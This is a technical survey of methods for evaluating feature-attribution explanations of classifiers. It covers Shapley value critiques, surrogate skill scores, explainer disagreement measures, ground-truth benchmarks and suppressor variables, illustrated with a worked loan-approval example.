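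That seems a strong reason to prefer the marginal version for describing a classifier. Sarpong and Commey cite Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, who recommend it for almost all uses because the conditional version confuses association with causation. For risk management, Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version because the marginal version queries the model on off-manifold inputs, which can produce implausibly large importances when features are highly correlated. TreeSHAP users also have to choose between a marginal mode and one that approximates the conditional version from the tree's own splits.

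### The dispute over Shapley values for classifiers

Since 2023, Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their colleagues have argued that even exact Shapley values can mislead people about which features matter. Their criticism uses a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

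Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give a small example with two features that are each 0 or 1. With one choice of its free parameter, the model returns these values:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1). Fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees the output 1, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0.75 with nothing fixed, 1 with x₁ fixed and 1.25 with x₂ fixed. Fixing x₁ therefore changes the average by +0.25 if it is fixed first and by −0.25 if it is fixed second, so its Shapley value is 0, while the irrelevant feature x₂ gets 0.25.

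Such cases are common among small classifiers. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) examined all 65,536 yes/no functions of four yes/no features and found that an irrelevant feature could get a nonzero Shapley value in 99.67 percent of them. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) found that an irrelevant feature could also outrank a relevant one in about 62 percent of the functions. A relevant feature could get a value of zero in 11.9 percent.

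Létoffé and colleagues prove that the problem occurs not just in toy models with a handful of outputs but also in yes/no classifiers with arbitrarily many features, models with continuous outputs, and smooth models whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate.

The loan model has this problem too. An applicant with debt one standard deviation below average, missed payments two below and income three below has a score of 0.5 and is refused. With average missed payments, the score would be −0.5 and the applicant would be approved. Yet the single-reference Shapley value of missed payments is 0, because replacing the average value with the applicant's lowers the score by 1 at average debt and raises it by 1 at the applicant's own debt. The zero therefore does not mean that missed payments played no part in this refusal.

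In *The Explanation Game* (2025), Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé attribute the problem to the value function, not to Shapley's formula. Averaging the model's output includes regions of the input space that have no bearing on the prediction, and changing the outputs there can give the Shapley values almost any value. An earlier repair, in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), instead averages whether the prediction stays the same, but this does not remove every problem for binary classifiers. The 2025 repair uses no averages and sets v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient and 0 otherwise, so irrelevant features always get a Shapley value of zero.

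If each of the original loan applicant's features can take only the applicant's value or the average, the minimal sufficient sets are {debt, missed payments} and {debt, income}. The repaired importances are then (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), the same as the hard-label Shapley values. But if income can go up to three standard deviations above average, debt and missed payments no longer guarantee a refusal. If all three features can vary that widely in both directions, only the full set is sufficient, and each feature gets 1/3. The repaired importances therefore depend heavily on which inputs count as possible, just as ordinary Shapley values depend on the reference.

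Checking sufficiency over all possible inputs is also too slow for complex models. The group's software, nuSHAP, checks it only against a sample of inputs, such as the training data, and estimates the scores from random orders. The guarantee then covers only the sampled inputs.

A value function that is either 0 or 1 is crude. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) instead uses the number of nearby inputs with a different label that a set of fixed features rules out. In the paper's example with three features, no single feature is sufficient but any two are, so the sufficiency scores are all 1/3. Seven nearby inputs have a different label. One differs from the explained input in features 1 and 2, four in 1 and 3, and two in 2 and 3. The new scores for features 1, 2 and 3 are 5/6, 1/2 and 1, so feature 3 ranks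 highest. The paper also offers a version based on the Banzhaf index, which weights all sets equally.

The examples prove that a Shapley value of zero doesn't show that a feature was unimportant, but it is less clear that the nonzero value for x₂ is a mistake. When x₁ is 0, x₂ moves the output from −0.5 to 1.5, and an average over possible inputs ought to reflect that. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) explicitly use "misleading" to mean that the scores fail to match relevance. Their proofs therefore show that two definitions of importance conflict, and the mismatch is an error only if one prefers their definition.

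The same paper compares the feature rankings of SHAP and nuSHAP, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1, and reports essentially no correlation. That fits the coil2000 dataset, where average overlap was 0.08 or lower, but not iris, where it was 0.84. A low overlap also doesn't show which ranking is better. Under the 2025 repair, adding a feature can only turn an insufficient set into a sufficient one, so no importance is ever negative, which is a drawback for anyone who wants signed importances.

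Researchers outside the group take the problem seriously. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* lists misleading importances among the known limits of Shapley methods. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper about database queries, suggests that its own Shapley-based measures could help.

### One family of local linear models

Han and colleagues show that eight well-known explainers all do the same thing, which is to approximate the model near the explained input with a linear function. In their framework, an explainer picks the linear function g that minimizes the average loss

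g* = argmin E[ℓ(s, g, x, ξ)]

where ξ is random noise that generates the neighbourhood and ℓ measures how badly g fits the score there. Some explainers use squared error, which compares outputs. Others use what Han and colleagues call gradient matching, which compares slopes. Some popular methods for images, such as Grad-CAM, don't fit the framework.

So no linear explanation can be best everywhere. They prove in their "no free lunch" theorem that however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error on some other neighbourhood is at least the distance between the model and the linear function closest to it overall. This distance is zero for a linear model, so a single explanation can be right everywhere.

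On the loan table, the line through the applicant with slopes (2, 2.5, −1) reproduces six of the eight log-odds exactly and misses the other two, where both debt and missed payments are average, by 2. The line built from the Shapley values is exact for the applicant, the reference and two of the mixtures, but misses the remaining four by 1. The slopes are better for studying small changes to this application, but accounting for the whole gap between the applicant and the average requires the Shapley values or Integrated Gradients.

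Han and colleagues suggest choosing between explainers by a test they call model recovery. If the model is linear, the explainer should be able to return it. For continuous features, this favors the gradient, SmoothGrad and the Gaussian fit, which return the coefficients. This test, like the comparison with coefficients by Potyka and colleagues, is reasonable for slopes, but even exact contributions would fail it.

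The following table gives each explainer's result for the applicant's log-odds, with the average applicant as the reference where one is needed. A query is one run of the model on one input.

| Explainer | Result (D, M, I) | Sum | Neighbourhood | The fit compares | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 2.5, −1) | slopes | Gaussian noise, shrinking to zero | Slopes | 1 gradient |
| SmoothGrad, signed | (2, 2.5, −1) | slopes | Gaussian noise | Slopes | 1 gradient per sample |
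| Linear fit to Gaussian samples | (2, 2.5, −1) | slopes | Gaussian noise | Outputs | 1 query per sample |
| Gradient times difference | (4, 2.5, 1) | 7.5 | The end of the line from reference to input | Slopes | 1 gradient |
| Occlusion | (4, 2.5, 1) | 7.5 | One feature replaced at a time | Outputs | N + 1 queries |
| LIME on mixtures, weight halved per replaced feature | (3.33, 1.83, 1) | 6.17 | Mixtures, mostly close to the input | Outputs | 1 query per mixture |
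| Integrated Gradients | (3, 1.5, 1) | 5.5 | The whole line from reference to input | Slopes | 20 to 300 gradients |
| Shapley values, exact | (3, 1.5, 1) | 5.5 | All mixtures, with Shapley weights | Outputs | 2ᴺ queries per reference |
| KernelSHAP | (3, 1.5, 1) with all mixtures | 5.5 | Sampled mixtures, with Shapley weights | Outputs | 1 query per mixture and reference |

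## Why quality is usually defined as faithfulness

A lender that attaches an importance vector to a refusal makes a claim about its classifier. An applicant contesting the decision, an auditor looking for discrimination, and an engineer looking for a bug all need to know what the classifier did with the application. A vector that misdescribes the classifier doesn't meet that need, however reasonable it looks. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. They argue that researchers should define and measure the two separately.

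### A sensible vector that is false

The refused applicant from the earlier example, whose missed payments got a Shapley value of 0, had debt one standard deviation below average, missed payments two below and income three below. Most people would guess that the low income counted against the applicant and that the low debt and few missed payments counted in the applicant's favor. The vector (−1, −1, 3) represents that guess.

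Suppose each number is the drop in log-odds when that feature alone is set to its average value. The correct vector is then (1, 1, 3). The lender would have approved this applicant if their payment record had been average. Their good record pushed them towards refusal because the term D·M is positive when debt and missed payments are both below average.

The guess is correct if each number instead means the effect of adding one of the applicant's values to an otherwise average application. Nobody can judge whether a vector is faithful without knowing what its numbers mean.

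The correct vector looks wrong because the lending policy is wrong. Somebody who rejected the vector as implausible would lose the evidence against the policy. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) point out in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* that an odd-looking explanation can come from a flawed model or a flawed explainer, and that we can't tell which by inspecting it. An explanation that looks sensible can also mislead. They cite the finding that some heatmaps for image classifiers closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the classifier. A person who sees the outline of a bird may well assume that the classifier relied on it.

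Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people should not judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. That is too strong for the loan model, whose formula is short enough to check, but it seems right for a large neural network. They also reject comparisons with explanations that people have labelled as correct, because such labels reflect what the model ought to do, and a wrong prediction needs an explanation as much as a right one. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the attached explanation reflects the model's reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

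### Stability, simplicity and usefulness

An explainer that returned (0, 0, 1) for every applicant would be perfectly stable and very simple, but wrong about nearly everyone, including the first applicant, whose largest contribution came from debt. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of evaluation measures, uses a similar example to argue that faithfulness is the foundation of the whole evaluation, because without it an explanation can be completely arbitrary.

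Stability can even conflict with faithfulness. On the hard-label scale, the importance of missed payments jumps from 0 to 1 when the first applicant's income changes from −0.6 to −0.4, although the lender refuses the applicant at both incomes. This jump reflects a real difference in the classifier, because an average payment record would reverse the decision at −0.4 but not at −0.6. A smoother vector would hide that difference. Yet the jump would count as a sign of unfaithfulness under a common assumption described by Jacovi and Goldberg, that similar inputs with similar outputs should get similar explanations.

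Usefulness is harder to separate from faithfulness, because people want explanations they can use. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer for a text classifier that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would learn from the highlights when to trust the classifier, and would make better decisions as a result. But every highlight would be false about which words the classifier used.

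In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) count an explanation as good only if it is faithful, stable and plausible. Their system withholds a prediction and leaves the decision to a person when it estimates that the explanation will fail this test. The vector (1, 1, 3) would probably fail because it is implausible, and sending that applicant to a loan officer would be sensible, but the fault would lie with the classifier. On three of their five benchmark datasets, Stradiotti and colleagues chose which features ought to be irrelevant by considering fairness or likely spurious correlations, so a faithful explanation of a discriminatory classifier would tend to count as low-quality. The test works for deciding whether to release a prediction, but as a measure of the explanation alone, it counts the classifier's faults against the explanation.

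### What researchers have measured

Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced an explainer at one of twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. In 33 percent of them, the only evaluation was anecdotal, typically a few examples that looked reasonable. Quantitative measures appeared in 58 percent and user studies in 22 percent, with some papers using both. The share of papers with only anecdotal evaluation fell over the period. But 73 papers measured exactly one property, and that property was often plausibility, measured as agreement with prior knowledge.

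Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that propose a measure or a variant of one, and they merged these proposals into 41 groups. They sort the groups in three ways. The first is by the property measured, of which there are seven: faithfulness (which they call fidelity), plausibility, simplicity, stability under small changes, consistency between repeated runs, coverage of all inputs, and efficiency. The second is by the type of explanation, and 25 groups suit feature attributions. The third is by how much the measure interferes with the model:

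- It uses only the explanation and the input.
- It also uses the model's outputs or internal activations.
- It changes the input and observes the response.
- It changes the model, for example by retraining it.
- It needs a special set-up in which the correct explanation is known.

More groups measure faithfulness than any other property, 18 of them directly and three in part. Plausibility is second with 12. Faithfulness is also the only property with measures at all five levels of interference. However, the most popular group, with 119 publications, compares explanations with a supposedly correct answer, and Dembinsky and colleagues warn that comparisons with answers annotated by people tend to measure plausibility.

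There are many measures of faithfulness, partly because nobody can observe a complex model's reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers therefore rely on proxies, which make different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for measuring faithfulness by degree, because an explanation is an approximation that always loses some information, and so every explainer will fail a strict yes-or-no test on some input.

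### The explanation as a small model

The most direct way to get a degree is to treat the explanation as a small model and check how closely it reproduces the classifier. Such a stand-in is called a surrogate. LIME, for example, fits a linear one around each explained input. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, defines the disagreement between a surrogate g and the classifier's probability p as

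D(g) = E[(g(X) − p(X))²]

where the inputs X come from a stated distribution μ. Lower values mean a more faithful surrogate, and 0 means perfect agreement on the inputs that μ can produce.

The Brier score, which is used to evaluate probability forecasts, gives a reason to square the error. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Suppose the outcome is 1 with the classifier's probability p. A forecast of g then has an expected score of (g − p)² + p(1 − p), and a forecast of p has an expected score of p(1 − p). The difference, (g − p)², is the extra error from using the surrogate in place of the classifier. This difference does not depend on whether real applicants repay their loans, so a surrogate that copies the classifier's errors scores well, as it should if the goal is faithfulness.

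The distribution μ can differ from the distribution used to fit the surrogate. An explainer might fit its line to samples made by adding Gaussian noise to an applicant's features, while an auditor wants to know how well the line matches the classifier on real applicants with similar files. Burger calls these the fitting distribution and the evaluation distribution. Even when they are the same, the evaluation needs fresh samples, because a flexible surrogate can overfit the samples it was fitted to.

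The surrogate can be fitted to the classifier's hard labels or to its probabilities. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both become the hard label 1, so fitting to the labels loses the difference between them. A weighted sum of the features can perfectly separate the refusals from the approvals in the eight rows of the loan table. A logistic regression fitted to those hard labels would therefore push its probabilities towards 0 and 1 unless its coefficients were constrained. For the row with the applicant's debt and income but average missed payments, the classifier gives a probability of 0.62, but the surrogate would give one near 1.

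### Skill relative to a simple forecast

A disagreement of 0.02 is hard to interpret by itself. If the classifier's probability hardly varies over the chosen inputs, even a constant would do that well. Burger therefore borrows the idea of a skill score from forecasting. Let r be a simple reference forecast, with disagreement D(r). Using g instead of r removes D(r) − D(g) of that disagreement, and as a share of the original this is

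skill = [D(r) − D(g)] / D(r) = 1 − D(g) / D(r)

Burger calls this Target-Model Skill. It is 1 when the surrogate agrees perfectly with the classifier, 0 when it does only as well as the reference, and negative when it does worse. If the reference r is a constant equal to the classifier's average probability, D(r) is the variance of the classifier's probability, and the skill is the share of that variance the surrogate accounts for.

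We can compute both numbers for the first loan applicant using the two lines from the comparison of explainers, one with the slopes (2, 2.5, −1) and one built from the Shapley values (3, 1.5, 1). The sigmoid converts each line's log-odds to a probability. If the eight rows of the table are equally likely inputs, the average probability is 0.435 and the constant forecast has a disagreement of 0.103.

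| Surrogate | Mean squared gap in log-odds | Mean squared gap in probability | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line with the applicant's slopes | 1 | 0.003 | 0.97 |
| Line from the Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.022 | 0.79 |

The Shapley line is closer in log-odds, and the slope line is closer in probability. The slope line is wrong only in the two rows with average debt and average missed payments, where the probability is low and the sigmoid is fairly flat. So changing the output scale can reverse the ranking, even with this direct measure.

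### Near the explained input and further away

Suppose that we divide the evaluation inputs into regions A₁, …, A_K that don't overlap. The overall average is then the average within each region, weighted by the region's probability:

D(g) = Σ μ(A_k) · E[(g(X) − p(X))² | X in A_k]

For the slope line, six of the eight rows have no error and the other two have an average squared gap of 0.014, so the total is (6/8) × 0 + (2/8) × 0.014, or about 0.003. A surrogate can thus have a good total and still be poor in one region. This matters most if that region surrounds the input being explained.

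Burger tested this on 2,000 artificial points with two features, arranged in two interlocking crescents. The classifier was a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units. Burger picked 50 places where the classifier's probability was between 0.49 and 0.51, and fitted a logistic regression at each one to 3,000 samples with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. Burger used another 4,500 samples for the evaluation. The reference forecast was the classifier's average probability over the fitting samples.

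| Distance from the explained point | Share of samples | Squared gap in probability | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The disagreement near the explained points is about twice the overall figure. The square roots give typical gaps of 33 percentage points nearby and 23 over the whole neighbourhood. At the explained points, where the classifier's probability is about 0.5, the surrogate was off by 19 points on average. The weak local fit barely affects the total because so few samples land close by. Nearby samples become even rarer with more features. For the same noise, only 0.7 percent of samples would fall within a distance of 0.3 if there were three features, and practically none if there were ten.

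The skill column averages 50 scores, one per explained point, so the average gaps in the table don't reproduce it exactly. The low skill near the points isn't fully explained by the classifier varying little there, which could make the constant forecast hard to beat, because the raw gap is also larger near the points.

Fitting to hard labels or to probabilities made almost no difference, with gaps of 0.1094 and 0.1093 near the explained points. This comparison is rough because the two fits constrained the coefficients differently. The experiment is also hard for a straight-line surrogate because the explained points all lie on a curved decision boundary and the noise is wide enough to cover much of the dataset. Narrower noise would probably have given a better local fit. The size of the difference may not hold for other data, but the warning about averages does because it follows from the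 formula.

### Impossible samples

Burger's second concern is whether the samples describe people who could exist. Using US census records from the Adult dataset, Burger generated 5,000 samples around each of 250 people and counted those with a negative age, capital gain or capital loss, or with weekly working hours outside the range from 0 to 168. Independent Gaussian noise produced at least one of these impossible values in 72.9 percent of samples, and noise that preserved the correlations between features did so in 73.2 percent. Samples drawn from the 150 most similar real records contained no such values.

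Most of the violations occur because symmetric noise can make zero values negative. If a person has no capital gain and no capital loss, each value becomes negative half the time. With independent noise, at least one is negative with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

The 73 percent figure is therefore specific to these five features. When Burger ran LIME's own sampler on six Adult features that included age and working hours but not capital gains or losses, only 0.2 percent of samples were physically impossible. Many of the others were still unusual enough to count as off-manifold. A detector based on distances to real records flagged 35.9 percent of LIME's samples, compared with 10.1 percent of real records it had not seen.

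A surrogate trained on impossible samples is fitted partly to applicants who cannot exist. That doesn't prove the surrogate is bad, and someone testing how a classifier handles corrupted data may want such samples. In the six-feature experiment, Burger scored the surrogates on the 50 most similar held-out records. LIME's sampler gave a squared gap of 0.0172, compared with 0.0064 for samples drawn from nearby real records. The samplers also differed in how widely they spread their samples, so unrealistic samples may not be the main reason for the difference.

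The same experiment shows that faithfulness and stability are different. Burger shuffled feature columns among the nearby records, which breaks the links between features but keeps each feature's values. The top-ranked feature then changed for 16 to 20 percent of people, while the squared gap stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. Redrawing the samples alone changed the top feature for 8 percent. Surrogates that are equally close to the classifier can therefore rank the features differently, and the squared gap is no basis for choosing between them.

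### Vectors without a surrogate

A surrogate can also match the classifier's outputs while relying on different features. In the earlier example, the classifier uses debt and ignores a second column that copies it. A surrogate that uses only the copy agrees with the classifier on every real record, so its skill is 1, yet it gives all the importance to the ignored column. Samples that vary the two columns separately would reveal the error, which is one argument for using unrealistic inputs. Dembinsky and colleagues found 34 publications that compare a surrogate's outputs with the model's, but only three that check whether the two also rely on the same features or have similar decision boundaries.

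Burger's measure needs a surrogate that makes predictions, and many explainers return only a vector. One could build a surrogate from the vector, but the score would then depend mostly on how it was built, which the explainer doesn't specify. Take (4, 2.5, 1), the vector from replacing one feature at a time. If we start from the applicant's log-odds of 3 and subtract each number when its feature becomes average, we get the slope line from before, with a skill of 0.97. If we start from the average applicant's −2.5 and add each number when its feature takes the applicant's value, we reach 5 for the applicant instead of 3, and the skill drops to 0.21. For vectors like this, the usual alternative is to change the highest-ranked features and see how the classifier's output changes. Dembinsky and colleagues trace this approach through 75 publications.

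## Scoring against a known correct explanation

If we had the correct importance vector for a prediction, we could score any other vector by how closely it agrees with the correct one. The usual measures of agreement come from research on how often explainers disagree.

### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at three companies. Twenty-two almost always ran several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most took disagreement to mean different top features, a different order among those features, or different signs. Twenty-four thought the sizes of the importances were not comparable across explainers.

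Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The table applies them to two vectors for the loan applicant, the gradient (2, 2.5, −1) and the Shapley values (3, 1.5, 1).

| Measure | Definition | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top-n features that appear in both vectors' top n | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both, at the same rank | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
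| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both, with the same sign | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that appear in both, with the same rank and sign | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient between the two rankings, from −1 to 1 | | | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both vectors put in the same order | | | 2/3 |

The gradient ranks missed payments first and the Shapley vector ranks debt first, so they share no top feature at n = 1. At n = 2, their top features are the same and have the same signs, but are in the opposite order. The score can range from 0 to 1, depending on the measure and on n.

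Yet both vectors are correct, since one contains slopes and the other contains contributions. If we replace the gradient with gradient times difference, (4, 2.5, 1), all six measures rise to 1.

Something similar probably explains part of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found. They compared six explainers on several datasets, including COMPAS, which has seven features describing 4,937 criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of explainers had a negative rank correlation on some defendants. But the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. Explainers from different pairs agreed less, as we'd expect if the first pair estimates slopes and the second estimates contributions.

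High agreement can also be misleading. Krishna and colleagues mostly used the top five of the seven COMPAS features, and two random selections of five would share 71 percent of their features on average.

They then showed 25 practitioners, 12 of whom they had interviewed, five pairs of explanations chosen because they disagreed strongly. When participants saw a conflict, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7 percent of the time it was an option, and gradient times input 7.0 percent. They typically said that a method had better theory or was newer, that its output matched their intuition, or that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these reasons shows that a vector describes the classifier correctly. The paper's headline figure is that 86 percent of participants used ad hoc rules or were unsure what to do, but this refers to 12 of the 14 people who reported meeting such conflicts in their own work.

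*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) separated the sources of disagreement by keeping the explainer, SHAP, the same and varying the model. Across 20 datasets, 76.8 percent of pairs of models that made the same prediction differed in at least one of their top three features, and 8.0 percent had none in common. For example, sex might be a top feature for a logistic regression but not for a tree ensemble that makes the same decision. Both explanations can be right because they describe different models.

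*GRANITE* (2026) counts two explanations of the same kind as disagreeing only if they differ in how they replace absent features or how they share out interactions. Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both explainers use the same output, features and value function. Without this check, finding that Integrated Gradients and SHAP disagree is not very informative.

Agreement doesn't prove that explainers are right either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explainers agree about them, and treats the amount of disagreement as a setting developers can adjust. To tell whether a vector is correct, we need to compare it with something other than a second explainer's output.

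### Where a correct vector can come from

Replacing one of the two vectors with a ground-truth explanation e* turns each agreement measure into a quality score, though rank correlation needs rescaling because it can be negative. Researchers can only do this for models they understand completely, so these scores mostly test explainers and can't directly grade the explanation of a real refusal by a complex model.

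The simplest source of e* is a linear model, and many benchmarks use its coefficients as the correct vector. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) instead uses small hand-built neural networks, each with one specific behavior, an idea borrowed from unit tests in software engineering. In one network, a yes/no feature cancels the effect of a continuous one, as when a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature uninformative. In another, the weight of a continuous feature depends on a yes/no feature. A third has features that add the same amount to every class's score and therefore can't affect the prediction. Where the benchmark has exact expected importances, the default score is the mean squared error.

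Lee and colleagues build the networks by hand because a trained network may not learn the rule that generated its data. An explainer that correctly described such a network would get a bad score when scored against that rule. Their tests also exposed an implementation discrepancy in a popular attribution library.

But some of the expected answers depend on the choice of reference. In one test, zero is a meaningful value for some features, such as heart rate, and their expected importance at zero is nonzero. An explainer that measures contributions from a reference of zero must return zero here, which is correct for that reference. With an average heart rate as the reference, it would return a large number.

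*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) uses models whose score is a sum of effects, each a function of one or more features. The loan model has this form. For the applicant, debt contributes 2, missed payments 0.5, income 1, and the interaction D·M 2. There are therefore four true contributions, but an explainer returns only three numbers.

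Their algorithm, MatchEffects, therefore groups effects that have features in common and compares the totals. Debt, missed payments and their interaction form a group with a total of 4.5, and income forms its own group with a total of 1. The Shapley vector (3, 1.5, 1) passes because 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. The vector (4, 2.5, 1) fails because its first two numbers add up to 6.5. However, the absurd vector (−10, 14.5, 1) would also pass. Carmichael and Scheirer also score how closely the grouped effects correspond, which gives 0.875 out of 1 here. This score depends only on which features the effects contain, so it is the same for all three vectors and doesn't help detect the absurd one.

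The error measure was cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point in the same direction and 1 for vectors at right angles. On three tabular datasets, SHAP's average error was at most 0.003, while LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. On 2,000 artificial formulas, every explainer's error grew with the number of features and interactions.

SHAP's lead is large, but the test favors it. When a model is a sum of single-feature effects, a feature's SHAP importance is by definition its effect minus its average effect, and Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back before comparing. SHAP's low error therefore shows that the software calculates this quantity accurately, but doesn't show that it is the right quantity to calculate. A variant that estimates the conditional version of Shapley values had errors of 0.111 and 0.209 on housing data. This variant spreads credit among correlated features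 by design, which would explain the poor performance that Carmichael and Scheirer call surprising.

LIME is at a disadvantage for a different reason, because Carmichael and Scheirer multiply its coefficients by the feature values to get contributions. If an effect is x² and x is 2, the true contribution is 4. The slope at that point is also 4, so even a perfect estimate of the slope would give a contribution of 8, twice the true value.

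### One vector for every input

Rawal and colleagues object to using linear coefficients as the ground truth. They propose two principles that a quality score should satisfy:

- Local contextualization: when the input changes, the score should not always favor leaving the explanation unchanged.
- Model relativism: when the model changes, the score should not always favor leaving the explanation unchanged.

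(A third principle, on-manifold evaluation, concerns scores that depend on artificial inputs.)

In their example, a model has two features with coefficients 0.7 and 0.3. The benchmark compares the explanation for every input with (0.7, 0.3), so it rewards an explainer that always returns the same global vector. Any explanation with two positive numbers, the larger one first, gets full marks on all the agreement measures, and it would still get them if the coefficients were (0.99, 0.01), (0.99, 0.98) or (0.02, 0.01). Rawal and colleagues call it absurd that the score is the same for such different models.

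The complaint about local contextualization depends on what the numbers mean. If they are slopes, the correct vector for this linear model really is (0.7, 0.3) for every input, and an explainer that returned anything else would be wrong. If they are contributions relative to an average of (0, 0), the correct vector changes with the input:

| Input | Correct slopes | Correct contributions |
|---|---|---|
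| (1, 1) | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.3) |
| (1, 4) | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.7, 1.2) |
| (−1, 1) | (0.7, 0.3) | (−0.7, 0.3) |

A benchmark that uses the coefficients as e* would give the exact contributions for (1, 4) a rank agreement of 0. This serious fault comes from comparing contributions with slopes, as Potyka and colleagues did. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, had already made this point about benchmarks that use gradients as the ground truth. The remedy is to set e* to the correct contributions, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which depend on both the input and the model.

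The complaint about model relativism is right about the six measures, but the fault lies in their use of ranks and signs. When the ground truth changes from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.99, 0.01), the measures do not register the change because the order and signs stay the same. A score based on Euclidean distance would register it, since the two vectors are 0.41 apart. Cosine distance is less reliable here because it ignores the overall size of the vectors. It is only 0.002 between (0.7, 0.3) and (0.02, 0.01).

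Krishna and colleagues had a good reason to use ranks, since their interviewees didn't believe that numbers from different explainers were on the same scale. That reason mostly no longer applies when e* is known, because a benchmark can specify the output, the reference and the units in advance.

Model relativism is a stronger objection to ground truths that don't depend on the model at all. Rawal and colleagues (2026) consider a Rashomon set, a group of models that make similar predictions but may work differently inside. Many image benchmarks count an explanation as good if it highlights the region that contains the object. If two models recognize the same object from different pixels, such a benchmark still counts the same explanation as good for both, and switching from ranks to distances would not change that.

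### Features with no link to the target

So far, e* has described the classifier. Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming and their colleagues argue that this is often the wrong standard. In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), they propose the statistical association property, which allows an explainer to give a feature nonzero importance only if that feature is statistically associated with the target, the real-world outcome that the model predicts.

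Their main evidence is the suppressor variable, a feature that doesn't predict the target by itself but improves predictions by removing noise from another feature. The carbohydrates in the earlier breakfast example are a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues also mention a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model has to correct for age.

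This small example uses made-up units and the formula from *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023). Let z be 1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones, let age A be 1 for old patients and −1 for young ones, and let blood pressure be B = z + A. The four combinations of health and age are equally common.

| Patient | z | B | A | Score s = B − A |
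|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, old | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sick, young | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Healthy, old | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Healthy, young | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Half the patients in each age group are sick, so predicting from age alone is no better than a coin toss. Blood pressure alone classifies at most 75 percent of patients correctly, because patients with a value of 0 can be either sick or healthy. The score B − A classifies every patient correctly.

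Now take the sick young patient, with B = 0 and A = −1. These are the importances for blood pressure and age, in that order:

| Explainer | Importances (B, A) |
|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −1) |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0), or marginal Shapley values | (0, 1) |
| Conditional Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Pattern | (1, 0) |

Integrated Gradients and the marginal Shapley values assign all the importance to age, so a reader could wrongly infer causation, as in the breakfast example. The Pattern method, which Haufe and colleagues favor for linear models, uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output. That covariance is 1 for blood pressure and 0 for age, and the result is the same for every patient.

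Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for a more general case with normally distributed noise. The gradient, LIME, both versions of SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations all involved the suppressor. The suppressor's weight in the best possible classifier could be more than twice the informative feature's, so looking only at the top features would not solve the problem. Pattern and a few other methods that use the statistics of the data gave the suppressor zero importance. Wilming and colleagues found the same fault in common faithfulness scores, because removing a suppressor makes predictions worse.

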